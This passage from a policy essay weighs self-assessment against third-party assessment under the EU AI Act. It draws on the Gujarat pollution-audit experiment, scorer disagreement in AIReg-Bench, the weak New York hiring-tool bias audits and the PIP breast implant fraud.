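"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Where factories hired their own auditors, the auditors reported 7% of readings over the limit, while the engineers reported 59%. Across all pollutants, about 29% of these auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that share by roughly 80%. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements reported more pollution at the factories under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the change.

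The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator enforced the limits. Honest audits changed factories' behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on the results. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

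The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so they can't say which one was responsible for the results. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they didn't randomise its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor can pass a higher fee back to the factory as a kickback, and rechecks do little if a reputation for leniency still attracts clients. The experiment lasted only two years, and the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors if it had run longer.

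Notified bodies have the same financial relationship with their clients as the Gujarat auditors had. They are mostly larger, carry insurance and answer to a notifying authority, which ought to make them more careful, though the threat of losing a licence did little in Gujarat. A second engineer can measure the same pollutant again, and a software test is even easier to repeat because a saved version doesn't change between visits. A greater difference is that notified bodies must also judge whether a result such as a 10% error rate is "appropriate", which no recheck can establish.

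### How far honest assessors disagree

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such judgements vary. A language model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems. Six people with legal training scored how likely each system was to comply with one article of the AI Act, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Three of them scored each excerpt. Their agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For one excerpt, on risk management for a credit-scoring system, the scores were 1, 5 and 5.

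One scorer leaned about 0.9 points towards strictness, and a second leaned about 0.6 points towards leniency. A provider that could choose the second scorer over the first would gain about 1.5 points on a five-point scale without anybody acting improperly.

Professional assessors would probably agree with each other more than these scorers did. The scorers, some of whom were law students, read only an excerpt and could not question the provider or run tests. Agreement rises to 0.786 when the strictest and most lenient scorers are excluded. Finished standards on data and accuracy should also improve agreement, since the scorers disagreed most on those subjects.

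AI models might one day relieve the shortage of assessors. Marino and colleagues gave ten of them the same task. The best model's score was within one point of the experts' median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Another model, o3 mini, gave higher scores than the experts on 54% of excerpts and lower scores on fewer than 2%. Newer models are probably more accurate, but a provider could still choose a lenient one.

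*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) also points out that an AI auditor may share the blind spots of the system it audits if both run on the same model. Suppose the auditor and the system each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss the same fault 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 5.5% of the time, so a second opinion from the same model is worth much less than it appears.

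Studies of real audits are harder to find. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a scoping review of audits of whole AI systems, found that more than 66% of the audits were only concepts or proposals, and that most had no external, independent auditor.

### Bias audits in New York

New York City has the largest set of published audits. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law the first of its kind in the United States. The auditor compares the rates at which a tool selects or favourably scores people of different sexes and races. The law sets no minimum ratio between these rates, so a tool can't fail the audit.

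For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues asked 155 students to search for these audits as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Across 391 employers, the researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 required notices telling applicants about the tool. They drew the sample mainly from companies that had hired Cornell University graduates, so it doesn't represent the whole labour market.

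The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two companies can therefore use the same software and have different duties, depending on how they describe their decisions. Of the 26 employers that answered a survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

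An employer also has a reason to withhold a bad result, since applicants could use it in a discrimination case. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes the researchers' suggestion that company lawyers may consider breaking the law less risky than supplying such evidence. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits the students found were below 0.8, the American rule of thumb for possible discrimination. This may be because the tools were fair or because employers with unfair tools did not publish their audits.

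EU providers make a similar choice when they decide whether a listed system is exempt from the high-risk class. They must register even exempt systems in the EU database, which gives authorities a list to start from, but the list omits any system whose provider never registers it.

### What the New York auditors measured

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every New York audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors. About 16% of the reports relied on test data instead of records of real applicants. In at least one case, the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the audit provided no information about the tool.

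In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. These gaps can greatly change the result. Suppose a tool recommends 200 of 500 women (40%) and 225 of 500 men (45%). The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.89, which looks acceptable. Suppose another 300 applicants did not state their sex, but all were women. If the tool recommended none of them, the rate for women would be 25% and the ratio 0.56. If it recommended all 300, the ratio would be 1.39.

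Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure would be 28%, which is still high for audits that some companies presented as proof of fairness.

Auditors could also pool data from several employers and jobs, which can hide discrimination. Suppose a tool recommends 50% of white and 30% of black applicants for office jobs, but 30% and 50% for warehouse jobs. If half of each group applies for each type of job, the tool recommends 40% of both groups overall, so the ratio between their rates is a perfect 1. Dunham (2026) reports on a Stanford study which found that tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role, in *Your AI hiring tool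 passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*.

Much of this was legal. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the city's rules let auditors decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, so the auditors did not hide every unfavourable result. But one auditor announced whether tools had "passed", and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed one.

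The city's own checks were weak too. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the enforcement agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the agency found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, which misrouted 75% of them. The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised to ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate. Enforcement may improve, as WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money and staff and a more aggressive commissioner.

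A New York auditor only has to calculate some ratios, whereas a notified body examines far more and can refuse a certificate. Internal control is closer to the New York audit, since the EU provider also chooses its own measures and test data.

### What a notified body didn't check

The French company PIP sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women and filled many of them with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, assessed the company's quality system and design file and made eight announced visits between 1998 and 2008. It never examined the implants or the company's business records, where invoices for silicone might have revealed the substitution. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, and a French court later convicted PIP's founder.

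A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued the notified body TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In *Schmitt* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty under the medical device law of the time to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations. The court left the conditions under which a patient can claim damages from a notified body to national law.

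Schmitt lost in Germany, but in 2020 the country's highest civil court accepted that patients can in principle claim damages from a negligent notified body. One French appeal court cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, and another found it negligent in 2021. An applicant or football supporter harmed by a certified AI system could face the same uncertainty.

The EU has since tightened medical device law, which now requires unannounced audits of manufacturers, including the maker of the tumour software, at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits but doesn't mention unannounced ones, so the company behind the football cameras may get advance notice of every audit.

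A dishonest AI provider could commit a fraud similar to PIP's by submitting one version of its software for assessment and selling another. This should be easier to catch than a change of silicone, because the notified body could keep a digital fingerprint of the version it tested and compare it with a customer's copy at almost no cost. Annex VII gives the notified body the access it needs to do this but doesn't require it to. The PIP case shows how much a notified body could legally leave unexamined, but as a single case of deliberate fraud, it can't show how common such failures are.

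### The case for self-assessment

The people who built a system often know best where it might fail, and an outsider may need weeks to learn the same things. Self-assessment can also lead to improvements, as it did when Autischer and colleagues assessed their emotion-recognition software. It saves small companies a notified body's fees and avoids the wait for one of the few available assessors. Even Marino and colleagues, who needed only six people to read documents, had to accept lawyers and students without specific expertise in the AI Act.

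Defenders can add that outside assessors are not automatically better. Gujarat's original auditors and New York's were all outsiders. If the maker of the CV tool had to hire a notified body of its own choice, it might pay thousands of euros for an opinion that added little. This overstates the case, because a notified body can demand the training data and run its own tests, which most New York auditors apparently could not do. Even so, an assessor's incentives seem to matter as much as its formal independence.

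Two other arguments are that providers remain liable for harm and that authorities can inspect them later. Liability works best when victims notice the harm and can trace its cause. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software released after 9 December 2026, but only for damage such as injury, destroyed property or lost data. It would help a patient whose tumour the software missed, but not a job applicant whom the software screened out. She could sue under equality law if she found out why the employer rejected her.

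How well inspections deter providers depends on how often authorities inspect and how many problems they notice. The CV company's fine could not exceed €60,000. If authorities examined one provider in ten each year and, like the New York agency, noticed about one problem in 17, the expected fine for a hidden problem would be about €350 a year. An order to withdraw the product is a stronger deterrent, but it would be just as unlikely as a fine.

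On these arguments, self-assessment is safest where users quickly notice failures and the provider suffers the consequences. The AI Act, however, generally requires a notified body to assess medical software, whose worst errors usually come to light eventually, and lets providers of CV-screening tools assess their own systems, although rejected applicants rarely discover an error. Legislators had a reason for this, since a missed tumour can kill, but as a result, the providers under the least pressure from their users' experience also face the lightest assessment.

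### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Random rechecks look the most promising, because they were part of the Gujarat reform and authorities can start them under existing powers. EU product law requires market surveillance authorities to check products on an adequate scale. These authorities could choose a random sample of registered systems, ask for the version on sale and repeat the provider's main tests.

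Rechecks deter notified bodies more than companies that assess themselves. Suppose an authority retests one system in five. A notified body with 15 clients has a 96% chance of having at least one client's system retested (1 − 0.8¹⁵), while a company with a single product has a 20% chance. Authorities would therefore need to retest self-assessed systems more often or impose heavier consequences. They would also need more than one opinion on questions of judgement, given how far the scorers in *AIReg-Bench* disagreed.

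Assigning assessors at random and paying them from pooled fees would address the conflict of interest more directly. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* gives its highest grade of independence only to auditors who are appointed and paid by someone other than the audited company and who have enforceable rights of access. Random assignment would conflict with the AI Act, which normally lets the provider choose its notified body. There are practical obstacles too. Random assignment would achieve little with only two bodies to choose from, and a flat fee that suited a simple attendance system would be too low for a complex one. The AI Office's procedure comes closest to independent appointment, since the Commission appears to choose the assessor.

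An inexpensive reform could be worthwhile. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the gross cost of their reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for AI, and the benefit of ranking job applications fairly is harder to calculate than the benefit of cleaner water.

Publication alone has weaker support, because New York's law gave companies with bad results a reason not to publish. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the authority, which would keep all the audits in one public place so that companies couldn't quietly replace old ones. The EU database provides part of this for listed uses, but it doesn't require the full test results. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a checklist for audit reports, including how the company selected its auditors, whether it had paid them before, and what it kept from them. The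 last item matters because AI companies are reluctant to give auditors access to their models, as *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) notes. A short list of these facts would help the hospital judge a supplier's outside audit and would reveal few trade secrets.

The Commission could also extend third-party assessment to CV tools under Article 43(6). It can impose all or part of Annex VII, such as an outside examination of the technical documentation and test data. Such an examination would suit recruitment software, where the main doubt is whether the provider tested the right things on the right people. But the power covers only which assessment procedure applies, so providers would presumably still choose and pay the assessor, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment.

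Every company that lawfully releases a system has signed a declaration of conformity, so these declarations can't show whether internal control works well enough to keep unchanged. Random retests of self-assessed systems from December 2027 would give the Commission an error rate, and retests of a similar sample of certified systems would show whether notified bodies make fewer errors.
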